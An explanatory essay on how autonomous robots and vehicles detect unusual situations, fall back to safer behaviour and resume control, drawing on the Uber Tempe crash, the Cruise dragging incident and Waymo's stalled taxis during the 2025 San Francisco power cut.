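One policy failed in 66 runs under altered conditions. In only 14 of these was there a saved state from which the robot had at least an even chance of recovering if the policy simply continued. With the script also available, there was such a state in 34 runs. In the other 32, neither response would have given the robot an even chance of recovering from any saved state, however early the alarm. Under some other conditions, the script made recovery less likely than leaving the policy alone.

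The robot could also give up and start again, which saves time if the run was going to fail and wastes it otherwise. Suppose 10 runs in 100 fail, stopping each of them early saves 20 seconds, and a needless reset wastes 60 seconds. The gate saves at most 200 seconds. About 3.3 false alarms would cancel that out, which is 3.7% of the 90 successful runs. With the values that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would lose its benefit once false alarms reached 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. A threshold calibrated to the usual 5% false alarm rate would be too sensitive.

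These limits apply to failures with minor consequences. Every failed run in the simulation ran out of time, and the researchers counted execution time and resets but did not count damage.

### A second without braking

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

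Uber's car was travelling at about 70 km/h when, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system found that it could no longer steer around the pedestrian and would have to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared to avoid her. Because false alarms could cause violent, needless manoeuvres, Uber had built in a one-second "action suppression" for such emergencies. During that second, the system held back the brakes while it checked whether the hazard was real or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the crash, and phone records show that she was streaming a television programme.

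When the second was over, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Instead, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the one-second suppression would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed its other restrictions on braking.

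The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining suppression with a rule that the system must not brake just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, to avoid possible interference between radars. When Uber resumed testing that December, it left the factory system on and let its own system brake up to the permitted limit even when braking could not prevent a collision.

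The need for hard braking, not novelty, triggered the suppression, so the case is only an analogy for a novelty gate. A novelty gate could still cause the same failure, because emergency braking tends to be necessary in unusual scenes. If the gate weakens whatever the policy proposes in those scenes, it weakens the braking too.

A gate might have helped in Tempe if it had slowed the car instead of holding back its commands. The system's labels were still alternating 2.7 seconds before the impact, a sign of uncertainty, when the car was about 50 metres away. Even with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

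### A fallback that could not see the pedestrian

Unlike the car in Tempe, which failed to brake, a robotaxi in San Francisco did harm by moving after it had stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two investigation reports to reconstruct what followed. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, set off again about a twentieth of a second later, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

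The car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre. Its designers wanted it to pull over after certain collisions and reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means standing still out of the way of traffic. According to an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected little of the pedestrian just before the impact except one raised leg (Cruise, 2024). The collision detector relied on this poor tracking and placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered the manoeuvre to the outermost lane.

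The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the system did not accept where the car had stopped. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

A collision detector started the manoeuvre, not a novelty detector, so the case is an analogy for any gate whose fallback relies on the same perception as the policy. Correctly flagging strange camera images may achieve nothing if the fallback then uses those cameras to look for a place to pull over. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared failures of sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the decision to permit a command and the assumptions behind the fallback. It recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually.

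A check on different sensors eventually slowed the Cruise car to a halt. The pedestrian's body was obstructing the car, which made one rear wheel turn by a different amount from the others, and the check detected this mismatch. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The check resembles a surprise signal because it responded to an unexpected result of the car's own movement without identifying the cause. In this case, it reduced the harm by suppressing a command that came from a fallback.

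### One power cut and a whole fleet

A false-alarm rate is an average over many runs, so a designer can't tell from it whether the alarms will come one at a time or all at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

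Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for a confirmation check before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut had affected nearly a third of the city, and so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog built up and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over so it could return them to their depots in waves.

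Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds. A single car waits half a minute, but if 300 cars send requests at the same moment, the ten people can clear only 20 a minute, so the last car waits 15 minutes. Waymo has not said in its account how many cars were waiting or for how long.

This is the closest of the three road cases to a novelty gate, because an unusual situation made the cars more hesitant. But Waymo doesn't mention a novelty score in its account, and describes the requests as a precaution from its early deployment. A fleet with identical novelty detectors would be vulnerable in the same way, since in a city where it rarely snows, every car's detector could flag snow as novel within the same few minutes.

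Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing a jam like that may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car separately.

The event that makes the cars stop can also keep them from restarting. The power cut disrupted mobile phone networks too, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car waiting for remote confirmation can't receive it without a connection. Axios warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stopped in the streets when emergency services most need the roads.

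### Stops caused on purpose

If a machine stops whenever something looks unusual, anyone who can make its surroundings look unusual can stop it without breaking into its software. This could be a prankster, a thief who wants the contents of a delivery robot, or someone who wants to block a road. The calibrated false-alarm rate gives no protection, because someone trying to cause alarms can create situations unlike the calibration runs.

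Raising the threshold would make such stops harder to cause, but it would also let more real hazards go undetected. A milder fallback avoids part of this trade-off. A delivery robot that slows down and continues to a staffed or well-lit place is a less attractive target than one that stops where it is, as long as its sensors still work well enough for it to move. The operator can also look for clusters of alarms at one place or time and send someone to investigate, whether the cause is a new hazard or a person.

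It is risky for a self-driving car to ignore a suspected prank and drive on, because someone waving wildly in front of the car to stop it for fun can look much like someone waving to warn of an accident ahead.

### Reopening the gate

After a stop, a person or an automatic rule has to return control to the policy. The simplest rule is a timer, such as Uber's one-second suppression or the hold times that prevent chattering, but a timer can expire while the hazard is still present. Another rule, used in Nagarjuna and Karnam's model, lets the machine move again once its surprise has fallen far enough.

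A falling score is weak evidence of safety. The detector may have adapted to the hazard, or the hazard may have moved out of view. The Cruise car lost track of the pedestrian while she was under it, so a score based on the objects it was tracking could have fallen when the danger was greatest. Koopman therefore recommends that a car not move after a collision until it is known where all vulnerable road users are, including anyone who might be underneath.

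After a recovery manoeuvre, the driving system *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks the normal planner's new proposals and resumes normal driving if one passes. If none passes, it plans another recovery. If it can't find an acceptable recovery, it brakes, and the braking does not have to pass the same check. The system therefore has the least assurance about its action when every other option has failed.

*Physical AI* extends the check to the task. In its example, a robot carrying a mug finds that its path leads into a restricted area, so it falls back to putting the mug down on a suitable surface. Before proposing another movement, the robot has to confirm that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the original goal still makes sense. If it can't, it may have to ask for help or abandon the task.

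| What reopens the gate | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A timer | The hazard passing quickly | The hazard is still there |
| A lower score | The detector still registering the hazard | The detector has adapted or lost sight of it |
| A new plan that passes a check | Accurate perception and prediction | The check shares the fault that caused the stop |
| A person | A connection and enough staff | Many machines ask at once, or the network is down |

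*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists four responses for the robot to try in order until one succeeds: stop, back up to the last state in which it had an acceptable action, plan again with more candidates, and ask a human to take over. If this rule is followed literally, the robot would never get past the first response, because the design assumes that a safe stop is always available. An implementer would have to add a rule for when a successful stop should lead to the next response. The paper also recommends that developers report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside how often it collides.

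Requiring human approval before the car moved again would probably have helped in the Cruise crash. Remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it set off again. They could see and hear that it had hit someone. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them would have been justified even if the car blocked the road. He suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the decision to let the car move by itself.

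The need for human approval was part of the problem in the power cut. Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but if the information is wrong, many cars could become less cautious at once. A company could instead make the rule depend on what caused the stop. A car that has hit something would wait for a person, however long that takes, while a car at a dark traffic light could pull over by itself if nobody answers within a minute.
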